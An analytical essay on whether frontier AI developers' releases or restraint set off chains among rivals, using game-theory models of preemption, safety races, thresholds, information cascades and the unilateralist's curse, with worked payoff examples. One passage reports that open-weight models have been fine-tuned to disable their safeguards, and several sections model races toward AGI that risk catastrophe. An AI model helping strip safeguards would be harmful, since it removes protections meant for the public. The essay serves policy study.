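# Whether one AI developer's release or restraint moves the rest of the industry

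## What would count as a cascade of releases

A handful of companies build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. In the United States they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, along with Google, Meta and xAI. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish models that come close. Each of these frontier developers considers what the others are doing when it decides when to offer a new model, to whom, and after how much testing. A release cascade is a chain in which one developer's release causes others to release sooner, to release something they would have withheld, or to release with weaker safeguards. Restraint, meaning a delay, a withheld model, a pause in training or a promise to accept limits, might similarly lead rivals to hold back. If such chains are real, one careless or careful company can shift the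 whole industry; otherwise, each company's decisions matter mainly through its own models.

It is hard to tell from the outside whether one developer's move caused another's. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic put off pre-training its next model until at least January, and that later that day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. One company may have been responding to the other, or both may have been worrying about the same thing for months and happened to publish on the same day.

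### Forms of release, and how far a developer can undo them

"Release" covers several different acts. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a cloud service or an API (an interface that lets other software send the model requests), downloadable, and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places specific models on a similar scale. Outsiders cannot use Google's Flamingo, can use Claude 4 and GPT-5 through an API, and can download Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek R1 and run it on their own computers.

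How reversible a release is depends most on who holds the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. In a hosted release, which here includes API access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. This lets the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists as advantages in summarising earlier work on "structured access". If a fault turns up, the developer can update or shut down every running instance with little disruption.

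A staged release gives access to chosen users first and widens it in steps, and the developer can stop at any step. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a version in which the developer starts with a few trusted partners, watches for trouble, and publishes the weights at the end only if it is confident that the risk is minimal. Besides deciding whether to release a model, the developer can choose who gets it first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this choice for attackers and defenders, using Anthropic's move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview as an example. A public release gives both sides the new model, while a pre-release gives it only to defenders and leaves attackers one generation behind. In the paper's model, when both sides improve equally, attacks intensify and defenders end up no better off.

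In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says such models come with "no undo button". Anyone can use and modify them without the developer's oversight. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says people have already fine-tuned (trained further) many open-weight models to disable their safeguards. The developer can publish a safer version later, but nobody has to switch to it.

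Once a model is out, its developer cannot take back any copies others have, or make rivals forget that such a model is possible and that people want it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports on a workshop about OpenAI's GPT-3, where participants suggested that a developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results, and that replication would get easier with time. This was a guess about how long rivals would need to rebuild the model rather than copy it.

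The two kinds of irreversibility differ in how quickly they spread a capability. Anyone with a copy of the model has the capability at once, while a rival that only knows which direction is worth funding still needs chips, data and months of work. So a developer that pulls a hosted model after a week may have ended the harm its own users could do with it, but still have prompted competitors to build similar models. A developer that announces a model and withholds it reveals less, because rivals learn that the capability is possible but not how much customers would pay for it.

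### How one release can move a rival

The most familiar mechanism is lost market share. A first-mover advantage is the lasting gain in users, data or revenue from releasing before rivals. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) traces it to several sources. Users' prompts and corrections improve the model, which draws in more users. Switching becomes harder once an assistant has learned someone's habits or is built into a company's workflow. The paper also lists developers using their own best models to build the next ones, but a developer can do this without releasing the model, so it is a reason to hurry training more than to hurry a launch.

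Commercial pressure of this sort was visible in September 2026. The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, a Reuters story based on three unnamed sources, said Anthropic was considering a launch to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down that same month. Astra had taken about 13% of the enterprise AI spending tracked by Ramp, an expense platform, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. The story also said that Anthropic was evaluating the next model's safety as part of the decision, and that investors expected the lead to change hands repeatedly.

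If the lead changes often, being first is worth less. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) acknowledges that first-mover advantages do not always exist, and that companies have less reason to cut corners for speed where those advantages are weak. Some usage data also suggest that the advantage of being first can be weak. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from the four leading US developers fell from 62% to 23% of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, between January and July 2026, even though their absolute usage nearly tripled. OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so its data probably understate how much customers elsewhere stay with one developer.

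A release also gives rivals information. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023, says that the company deploys successive models partly to gain experience of operating them in the real world. Competitors can learn from those deployments too, including how much demand there is. For example, Moonshot AI had to pause new subscriptions within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it could not serve everyone who wanted one. Competitors may also learn about safety, if their models rest on similar foundations and so share faults. This information can slow a rival down as easily as speed it up. In Choi and colleagues' model, a developer sometimes does best to wait and let the other company find out whether the technology is safe. They assume that a developer can prevent further harm by withdrawing a model that proves unsafe, which is reasonable for a hosted release but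 not for an open-weight one.

Blame is another possible mechanism, though the case for it rests on reasoning, not measurement. The first company to release a model with a worrying ability gets the press coverage and perhaps the lawsuits. The second can argue that its own release adds little danger because the ability was already available. This will sometimes be true, but developers have an incentive to believe it, and several could each make the argument honestly while the total risk rose. Good evidence would be an internal memo showing that a company approved a release because a competitor already offered the same ability.

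Finally, a release can give rivals something to build on. Techniques from open-weight models frequently end up in proprietary ones, and improvements in closed systems inform open research, according to the *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update. Competitors can also learn from a hosted model by sending it many queries and training their own model on the answers, which engineers call distillation. Anthropic accused Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and MiniMax of doing this in February 2026, through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. The claims remain contested, and Taboga gives a reason to think that copied answers transfer only part of the ability. If an imitator departs from what its teacher would do with probability ε at each step, independently, then the chance that it does so at least once over T steps is 1 − (1 − ε)^T. With ε at 0.5% and a task of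 200 steps, that chance is about 63%, and a model that has only studied what its teacher did has not learned how to recover.

Restraint could spread in some of the same ways. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that it does, because other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them, and because when recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in it. This is a founder's testimony about his own strategy, and it includes no counts. However, a developer that slows down alone may lose ground. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* likens this situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If developers would in fact prefer to slow down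 so long as the others did, it is a coordination game, and the prospects for restraint are better.

### A changed date, a changed decision, changed safeguards

If one company's release prompts a rival to act, how strongly this suggests a cascade depends on what the rival changed. Suppose a company has finished building and testing a model and plans to launch it on Thursday, but launches on Tuesday because a competitor launched on Monday. The public gets the same model with the same safeguards two days early, which is weak evidence of a cascade. If the company used to spend those two days on final safety tests, the concern is that it skipped them.

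If leading US companies are often only a few months apart, as Amodei says, a longer shift of a month or two in a launch date could change who is ahead, and so what the next company feels it has to do. He called Anthropic's six-week training delay substantial for that reason, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

A developer's decision has changed if it releases something it would otherwise have kept back, or releases it in a form it would otherwise have avoided. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released open-weight models that August. Taboga interprets releases like this as partly a response to Chinese competition. If he is right, the effect was large, because it made the weights permanently available. But OpenAI's release came more than six months after R1, so it could well have had other causes.

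Changes to safeguards are the hardest effect to see. A developer under pressure might shorten its testing, loosen the model's refusals or skip an outside review and still launch on the planned day, so a record of release dates will miss this kind of cascade. Outsiders also rarely know what testing the company would have done without a rival.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Developers can act alike without influencing one another. A common cause, such as a technical advance or a new law, may push several of them the same way at once. *Racing to Release* (2026) studies Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where many developers adapt the same base model and compete for attention. A burst of new models there could come from rivalry, but a popular new base model would produce one even among developers who ignored each other.

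Developers on independent schedules will also launch close together by chance, more often than one might expect. If four rivals each release a notable model every 60 days on average, on unrelated dates, the chance that at least one of them launches in the week after any given release is 1 − e^(−4×7/60), or about 37%. For a window of two days, it is about 12%. These numbers are invented, but with any schedule near this busy, two launches in one week are very weak evidence that one prompted the other.

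Companies also sometimes time an announcement to share or steal a rival's publicity. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes Altman marking the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, on 30 November 2026, with a post that appeared alongside the essay. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, which gave it its own reasons to speak. Timing an announcement around a rival's is a kind of influence, but it may be limited to publicity.

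Four checks help separate these explanations, and the simplest is the order and speed of the response. A response must come after the release that caused it, and late enough for the company to have produced it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 appeared. Training a frontier model takes longer than that, so Kimi K3 could have affected the launch date at most. Some commentators suspect that US developers keep finished models in reserve for such moments. Taboga finds the sequence consistent with that but no public evidence to confirm it. He does not try to isolate the effect of a release even on daily share prices, which provide far more data than a list of launches. Markets reacted to R1 several days late and to Kimi K3 almost at once. Both episodes fell in an earnings season, and the second also coincided with renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

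Documents that name the rival are stronger evidence. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* quotes Altman writing in September 2026, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", which makes the link explicit. OpenAI's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, names no competitor. Neither fact should carry too much weight, because companies dislike crediting a rival with a good idea and are quick to cite competition as the reason for something they wanted to do anyway. Private messages from before the decision are stronger evidence than public explanations after it.

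Evidence of earlier plans can partly settle whether one developer's announcement prompted another's. Altman was already arguing by 4 November that human control should constrain AI progress. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay calling for shared limits on development, and Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes the later proposal as building on that essay. Anthropic's announcement came after these statements, so it could have affected the proposal's timing or wording but not its basic idea.

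The check people most often skip is looking at the developers who did not follow. Between 15 and 17 July 2026, around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3, shares in the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35.1% and 17.1%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also build large models but earn their money across many businesses, lost about 1% each, and Xiaomi rose. General bad news about Chinese AI ought to have hurt them all. The losses were concentrated among Moonshot's most direct competitors, which fits the idea that its release caused them, though Taboga calls the pattern descriptive. The same comparison works for restraint. Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down in September, but The Tribune reported in November, citing The Washington Post, that both their companies had kept releasing advanced models.

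## Models of timing: releasing first or waiting

Economists describe races of this kind as preemption games. Each firm would do better to wait if it had no rival, because the product gets cheaper or better with time, but each also gains by going first. The standard model is from Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). In it, two firms can each adopt a new technology once, at any date. The cost of adopting falls over time, and the first firm to adopt earns more until its rival adopts too.

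Suppose both firms plan to adopt in December. Either could adopt on the last day of November instead, at almost the same cost, and have the market to itself for a while. Its rival, expecting this, would rather adopt a day earlier still. The planned dates keep moving earlier until adopting first is so expensive that it is worth no more than adopting second. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalization.

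The other firm then has nobody left to beat, so it adopts later, at whatever date suits it best. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014), in *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, give a formula for that date. The firm picks the time t that maximizes (π/r)e^(−rt) − c(t), where π is its yearly profit after adopting, r is the interest rate, and c(t) is the cost of adopting at time t in today's money. It waits as long as another day's delay saves more in cost than it loses in profit.

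Firms do not always race to adopt first. Fudenberg and Tirole find that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms adopting late is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own plan.

For an AI developer, the falling cost could represent the effect of safety work, since a model released later has fewer faults left to cause the developer losses. But these games assume that the technology works and that adoption is final. An AI developer may discover after launch that its model is dangerous, and it can withdraw a model that it hosts.

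### Testing, withdrawal and a rival's experience

Choi and colleagues include both of those features in a model with two firms and two periods. Each firm's technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe technology earns the firm 1 per period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe one costs the firm L in liability and causes harm D to society, where D is at least as large as L. In the first period, each firm either releases its technology or holds it back and tests it.

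A safe technology always passes the test, and an unsafe one fails with probability β, so a pass makes danger less likely but doesn't rule it out. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.8, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 17%. Each firm keeps its test result private, but a release shows everyone whether that firm's technology is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws it at the end of the period and incurs no further losses.

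The two firms' technologies may share faults, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how correlated their risks are. At 0 the risks are independent, and at 1 the products are either both safe or both unsafe, so one firm's release shows whether the other's product is safe. If only one firm released early and both are selling in the second period, the early firm keeps a market share k of more than half.

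Most of the analysis concerns technologies for which an untested release has a negative expected payoff, E = (1 − λ) − λL, in the period it happens. Otherwise both firms would release at once and testing would not matter. A firm that releases early therefore accepts an expected loss in that period to gain either a larger share later or knowledge about its own technology.

With perfect tests (β = 1) the knowledge is worth nothing, since a firm could get it by waiting. Two firms that coordinated to maximise their combined profit would both wait. What remains is the larger share, whose expected value is

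G = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½),

where δ is the weight that firms put on the second period. If the rival waits, going early is worth E + G compared with waiting. If the rival goes early, it is worth ½E + G, because two firms that release together split the market and also split the first-period loss. A rival's release therefore makes a firm keener to release.

For example, if λ = 0.55, L = 1, δ = 1 and ρ = 0.5, then E is −0.10.

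- If a lone first mover would keep 90% of the later market, G is about 0.13. Each firm releases early whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.
- If it would keep 60%, G is about 0.03 and both wait.
- If it would keep 70%, G is about 0.065. That is too little to justify going early alone, but enough to justify going early if the rival does. Both waiting is an equilibrium and so is both releasing, although both firms prefer the one in which they wait.

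The 70% case is the one attributed to "fear of missing out". A firm cannot tell from the technology or the market which of the two equilibria it is in, so it has to guess what the other firm will do.

Shared faults make the race more likely here. This is because taking share from a rival helps a firm only if the rival is there in the second period, and two similar technologies are more often both safe. If ρ were 0 in the 70% case, G would fall to about 0.04 and both firms would wait.

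Weaker tests create the opposite problem. Firms can then learn something from an early release that testing may miss, and if their technologies are similar, each would rather learn from the other's release. As a result, it can happen that only one firm releases early, or neither does, even when their combined profit would be higher if both did. Firms also have a reason to wait even when their technologies have nothing in common, because a rival's early release may turn out to be unsafe and force it out of the market, leaving the whole market to the firm that waited.

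For the general case, Choi and colleagues set L and δ to 1 and find three regimes. Which one applies depends on the risk and on the share that a lone first mover keeps.

| Chance that a technology is unsafe | Race to the bottom possible | Too few early releases possible |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | if the first mover keeps more than about 61% | if it keeps less |
| 60% | if it keeps more than 75% | if it keeps less |
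| 70% | no | at any share |
| 80% | no | no: both wait, as their joint profit requires |

"Possible" means the problem arises for some combinations of test quality and shared risk. The table also assumes that firms settle on the better equilibrium when there are two. Without that assumption, races driven by fear of missing out can also appear in the second regime, and even between firms whose risks are independent.

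Risks above 50% follow from setting the liability equal to one period's profit, and they seem unrealistically high for a product anyone would launch. If the liability were ten times the profit, an untested release would lose money on average once the risk passed about 9%. I would put more weight on the order of the regimes than on the exact risk levels that separate them.

"Too few" also means only too few to maximize the firms' combined profit. Choi and colleagues show that if the harm to society is large enough and the two periods count about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. In that case, a reluctance to go first may benefit everyone else even though it costs the firms money.

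Better tests do not reliably prevent the race. They make waiting more valuable to the two firms together, but they do not change the first mover's extra share. Test quality also affects how a firm responds to its rival. If a firm learns more from its own tests than it would from the rival's experience, it has no reason to wait and watch, and an early release by the rival makes it more eager to release. If it would learn more from the rival's experience, an early release by the rival can be a reason to wait. The same launch might therefore lead one competitor to release sooner and another to wait.

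In this model, though, the firms make their first-period choices simultaneously, so both may release early because each expects the other to, without having seen the other move. Tracing how one firm's release leads to another's requires a model in which the firms move in sequence.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Two firms, A and B, use the same technology, which is unsafe with probability 0.2. Before the main market opens, testing will reveal whether the technology is safe. A firm that releases early earns 10 if it is safe and loses 100 if it is unsafe, an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. The main market is worth 100 if the technology is safe and nothing otherwise, an average of 80.

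If both wait, they split the later market and expect 40 each. If only one releases early, and we assume it keeps 70% of that market, it expects 56 − 12 = 44 and the firm that waited expects 24. If both release early, neither has a lead, and each expects 40 − 12 = 28. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B releases early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases early | 28, 28 | 44, 24 |
| A waits | 24, 44 | 40, 40 |

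Developer A does better by releasing whether developer B waits (a payoff of 44 rather than 40) or releases (28 rather than 24). The same is true for B, so both release and get 28 each, although each would get 40 if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise from B to wait would not help, because A gains 4 by releasing whether or not B keeps its word.

The dilemma depends on the size of the lead, because with these numbers releasing alone beats waiting only if the first mover keeps more than 65% of the later market. Whether AI developers can expect a share close to that is disputed. An essay in Lawfare argues that AI products have few of the network effects that would let a first mover stay dominant, and that rivals quickly copy what a leader knows.

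This result also depends on B responding slowly. If B could answer A's release soon enough to cancel the lead, A would end up with 28 instead of 44 and would do better not to release first.

With the other numbers unchanged, a lone first mover might keep only 60%, and two firms that both release an unsafe technology might each lose 60 instead of 100, perhaps because each has fewer users or because they share the blame. Releasing alone then yields 48 − 12 = 36, and the firm that waited gets 32. If both release, each loses 4 on average in the early period (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4) and ends up with 36.

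| | B releases early | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A releases early | 36, 36 | 36, 32 |
| A waits | 32, 36 | 40, 40 |

This is a coordination game. If B waits, A should wait (40 against 36), and if B releases, A should release (36 against 32). Joint waiting and joint release are both stable, as in Choi and colleagues' fear-of-missing-out case. The reason is similar too, since releasing carries a smaller penalty when the other developer also releases.

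If A launches in this game, B's best reply is to launch too, even though B would otherwise have been content to wait. This is a small release cascade. But A can foresee that B will follow, leaving A with 36 instead of the 40 it would have got by waiting. If both firms understand the game and agree about the payoffs, neither launches first.

The chain begins only if the firms or their beliefs differ in some way. A might expect B to launch anyway. If the two must decide simultaneously, A should release once it thinks B is more likely than not to release. A might also be more optimistic about safety. If A puts the risk at 10% while B still puts it at 20%, A expects 48 from a joint release and 45 from joint waiting, so it launches and B follows. With these payoffs, A launches if it puts the risk anywhere below one in seven. Or A might have a private reason to hurry, such as wanting to launch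 before it lists its shares. A releases if launching early is worth more than an extra 4 to it for that reason.

In each of these cases, A acts for its own reasons, and only B's launch is a response to a rival. B might also infer from A's launch that A's tests went well, which is how an information cascade starts, but the example doesn't depend on that inference.

### Releases that nobody can undo

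So far, a firm that releases an unsafe technology takes one loss and withdraws it. If firms in the earlier prisoner's dilemma could not withdraw the technology, and so lost a second 100 when it was unsafe, the expected value of releasing would fall by 0.2 × 100 = 20. Releasing alone would fall from 44 to 24, below the 40 from joint waiting, and releasing alongside the rival would fall from 28 to 8, below the 24 from letting the rival go alone. Both firms would therefore wait, as they would with any second loss above 20.

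If the second 100 falls on outsiders instead, every number in the table stays the same and both firms release. Irreversibility makes a developer more careful only to the extent that the developer bears the resulting losses. If copied model weights mostly harm people who have no claim against the developer, being unable to recall the weights will do little to slow the race.

Choi and colleagues add that a firm that cannot withdraw an unsafe technology gains nothing from learning through release whether it is safe, because it cannot act on what it learns. In their model, a single firm would then never release an untested technology if doing so loses money in one period. They also calculate that a single firm has the same incentives as society when its liability is D/(1 + C), where D is the harm and C is what consumers gain from a safe product, relative to the firm's profit. If consumers gain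 as much as the firm does, the right liability is half the harm. Even with liability set correctly, each of two rivals would still want to release first.

A catastrophe might also hit both firms, whichever of them caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a preprint from December 2025, argues that this shared loss cancels out when the firms decide when to release, so fear of coming second dominates.

 

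In the example this holds only for a firm that expects its rival to release. Suppose that both firms lose another 100 if either makes an unsafe release, and that a second release adds nothing to the loss. If B releases, A bears that loss either way, so A compares only the remaining payoffs, which are 8 for releasing and 4 for waiting. If B waits, A can avoid the loss by waiting too, and gets 40 instead of 24. The shared catastrophe has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game in which the bad outcome is much worse. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches its bleaker conclusion by assuming that the winner takes everything and the loser even gives up its sovereignty, stakes that few commercial launches have.

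### Whether release dates should cluster

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, applies the preemption game to frontier models. The paper is an unreviewed preprint that Qi labels preliminary and incomplete. Qi assumes that each model improves with development time, at a diminishing rate, and becomes less harmful as it improves. The first of two firms to release takes a share α of the market and the second takes the rest; if they tie, they split it equally. Qi concludes that both firms release at the same time, earlier than a monopolist would and earlier than is good for society, and predicts that release dates in the industry will cluster.

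Qi's prediction that the two firms release together does not follow from the model. In the main numerical example, the first mover takes 70% and the predicted joint release comes at time 0.38. A firm that releases then earns about 0.15. If it lets its rival release first and waits until 2.40, the date a monopolist would choose, it earns about 0.21. So it should wait, and the two launches should be far apart, as Fudenberg and Tirole found for two firms. Qi's own first lemma also rules out a tie this early, because either firm would gain by releasing slightly sooner.

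Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler show that launches can cluster when there are three or more firms. If being second is much better than being third, firms compete hard for second place, and the second launch comes early. A firm that wants to be first has to launch earlier still. If a short time alone in the market is not worth much more than sharing it with one other firm, no firm does this, and the first two launches happen together. No firm in this model learns or benefits from another's launch. A burst of releases is therefore compatible with pure preemption, with learning from rivals, and with the coincidences that any busy schedule produces. Qi counts a run of launches in November 2025 as striking confirmation, but it is weaker evidence than that.

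Two of the preprint's other results depend heavily on how it sets up the market. More competitors lead to earlier releases, because the first mover's share stays fixed while more firms split the rest. A compulsory waiting period makes models worse, because firms announce sooner to keep their place in the queue and can't improve a model after announcing it. Qi acknowledges that if firms could keep working on the model during the wait, the delay would improve quality.

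### Choosing how careful to be

A developer can also hurry by cutting safety work, whatever its release date. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses only its level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

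If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. If two teams know each other's capabilities and e is still 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to two thirds, because a leader with a close competitor cuts safety to stay ahead.

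That last result bears on releases, since launching an AI system is one way to show rivals how capable its developer is. But the model covers a single race with a single winner, and in it no team can release something, watch what happens and withdraw it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the dangerous equilibrium through a cascade, each lowering its safety a little in response to the others. They calculate where this process would end but don't model its steps.

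*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects that reaching AGI will harm the firm more than it helps. Dziuda explains in an account by UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. The same reasoning kept A releasing in the shared-catastrophe example once it expected B to release.

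The number of firms also determines how extra resources affect safety. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. Below the critical number of firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms that still expect to gain from AGI spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above that number, it makes AGI more dangerous.

This model gives more reason for hope about restraint than the prisoner's dilemma above, where B releases no matter what A promises. According to UChicago Harris, if one firm commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, and its competitors believe the commitment, they should slow down too, and all the firms can end up better off. The difference is probably that firms in this model choose how fast to go, so each can ease off a little when a rival slows down, whereas A and B can only release or wait.

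## Models of following: thresholds, inference from rivals and the most optimistic developer

In the games above, each firm predicts its rival's move and chooses its own accordingly. Developers may also follow one another in simpler ways. One might wait until enough competitors have released a certain kind of model, or take a competitor's release as a sign that such models are safe. Either way, a single release could set off many others. But several developers can also make the same mistake without following anyone.

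### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies decisions such as joining a riot or a strike, where a person's gains and losses from taking part depend on how many others do. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person finds joining worthwhile. Someone with a threshold of 0 acts even if nobody else does.

His main example is a crowd of 100, but the same reasoning applies to ten developers whose thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The developer with threshold 0 releases a model, which leads the developer with threshold 1 to release, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all ten have released. If the threshold of 1 is changed to 2, the developer with threshold 0 still releases, but nobody follows because the others all need to see at least two releases first.

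An industry with ten releases and an industry with one can differ by only one step in one company's threshold. Yet an observer would probably call the first reckless and the second careful apart from a single rogue. For this reason, Granovetter warns against inferring what people want from what the group ends up doing.

The tipping point is the number of developers that must move before the rest find it best to follow. In the industry where the chain stops, it is two. If any other developer released for its own reasons, the remaining eight would follow.

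More generally, if r(t) is the share of developers that have released by step t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 potential rioters whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation and kept the average fixed, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

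Some releases may also count for more than others. Granovetter considers people who give a friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's. If one of the two developers with threshold 2 gave double weight to the first mover's release, it would follow, and so would everyone else. It might do so because the two companies compete for the same customers. But people also notice when their friends stay out. In Granovetter's simulations, almost any pattern of friendship could disrupt the riot of 100, and the most common result became a single rioter, while the outcome was much more stable in the crowd where the riot had stopped at one person.

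A threshold describes when someone acts, not why. An upcoming share listing might lower a developer's threshold, and fear of lawsuits might raise it. Granovetter's model explains little if most developers are responding to a common cause, like people who open their umbrellas when it starts to rain.

### Reading a rival's release as a test result

In an information cascade, later movers set aside their own evidence because of what earlier movers did. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) introduced the idea.

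Suppose several developers are considering the same kind of technology, which is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Each runs a private safety test that gives the right answer two times in three, and each releases if it thinks the technology is more likely safe than not. They decide in a fixed order and see earlier decisions but not earlier test results.

Developer A has only its own test result, so it releases if that result is good. If A releases, developer B can infer that A's result was good. B releases if its own result is good too. If B's result is bad, the two results cancel out, leaving even odds. Banerjee assumes that someone in this position follows their own evidence, so B holds back. B's decision therefore also reveals its result.

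If A and B both release, developer C knows that both had good results. Suppose C's own result is bad. A good result is twice as likely when the technology is safe (2/3) as when it is unsafe (1/3), so by Bayes' rule each good result doubles the odds of safety and each bad one halves them. Starting from even odds, C gets

1 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 2.

The odds are two to one that the technology is safe, so C releases despite the bad result of its own test. C would also have released after a good result, so developer D learns nothing new from C's decision. D and every developer after it are in the same position as C was.

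If the technology is unsafe, each developer has a one in three chance of a falsely good result. The chance that A and B both get one, which starts a release cascade, is 1/9. The chance that both get bad results, which makes everyone after them hold back, is 4/9. Otherwise the two results cancel and C decides as if it were first. The probability that the wrong cascade forms first is therefore (1/9) ÷ (1/9 + 4/9) = 0.2. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume instead that a developer facing even odds tosses a coin. B then sometimes releases after a bad result, and the probability of a wrong cascade rises to about 0.29.

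A developer that relied only on its own test would release an unsafe technology a third of the time. Following others makes each later developer less likely to be wrong, but it also makes developers more likely to be wrong together. If ten developers each acted only on their own tests, the chance that all ten would release an unsafe technology is 1 in 59,049. In a cascade, nearly all of them do so about one time in five.

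Publishing test results breaks the chain because a developer's evidence then reaches the others even when it doesn't change that developer's decision. If C releases but publishes its bad result, D sees two good results and one bad one. If D's own result is also bad, the odds are even and D holds back. A single published result can have this effect even after hundreds of releases, because all the later releases still depend on what A and B found. That result could come from an outside evaluator.

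With few developers, however, publishing results improves decisions only slightly. If the technology is unsafe, the fifth developer in line releases it about 23% of the time when it sees only the earlier developers' decisions and 21% when it sees every result. For the ninth developer, the figures are 21% and 14%.

Better information at the start can make an industry-wide mistake more likely. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes "fashion leaders", whom others believe to be better informed. Suppose A's test is right 70% of the time and everyone knows it. B now follows A even after a bad result of its own, because A's evidence is slightly stronger, and so does everyone else. The whole industry then relies on one test, and the probability of a wrong release cascade rises from 20% to 30%. A company with a deserved reputation for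 careful testing could mislead its rivals in this way.

### The most optimistic developer

Developers who pay no attention to one another can still release too much. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. Each member wants to act only if the action does more good than harm, but may misjudge whether it does. The action happens if even one member is too optimistic.

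If each of N developers has an independent probability p of misjudging a harmful release as worthwhile, the probability that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five developers and p = 0.1, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. In this example, no developer is selfish and their estimates are unbiased on average.

With p = 0.1, two or more of the five developers release only about 8% of the time. If the harm is hard to see and each developer has an even chance of missing it, that rises to 81%. An outsider could easily mistake these releases for a cascade, with the later developers following the first.

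Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. Sharing evidence and reasoning may achieve this, though people often still disagree, and some information is too dangerous to share.

A developer can also correct its estimate without talking to anyone, by asking how good the release would be if every other developer had judged it harmful. A sensible bidder in an auction makes a similar correction, offering less than its own estimate of an item's value because the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. In one of the paper's examples, the values of possible actions average zero, and both those values and the errors in judging them have a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should do so when their estimate is above 0. With two people, each should act only if their estimate is at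 least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

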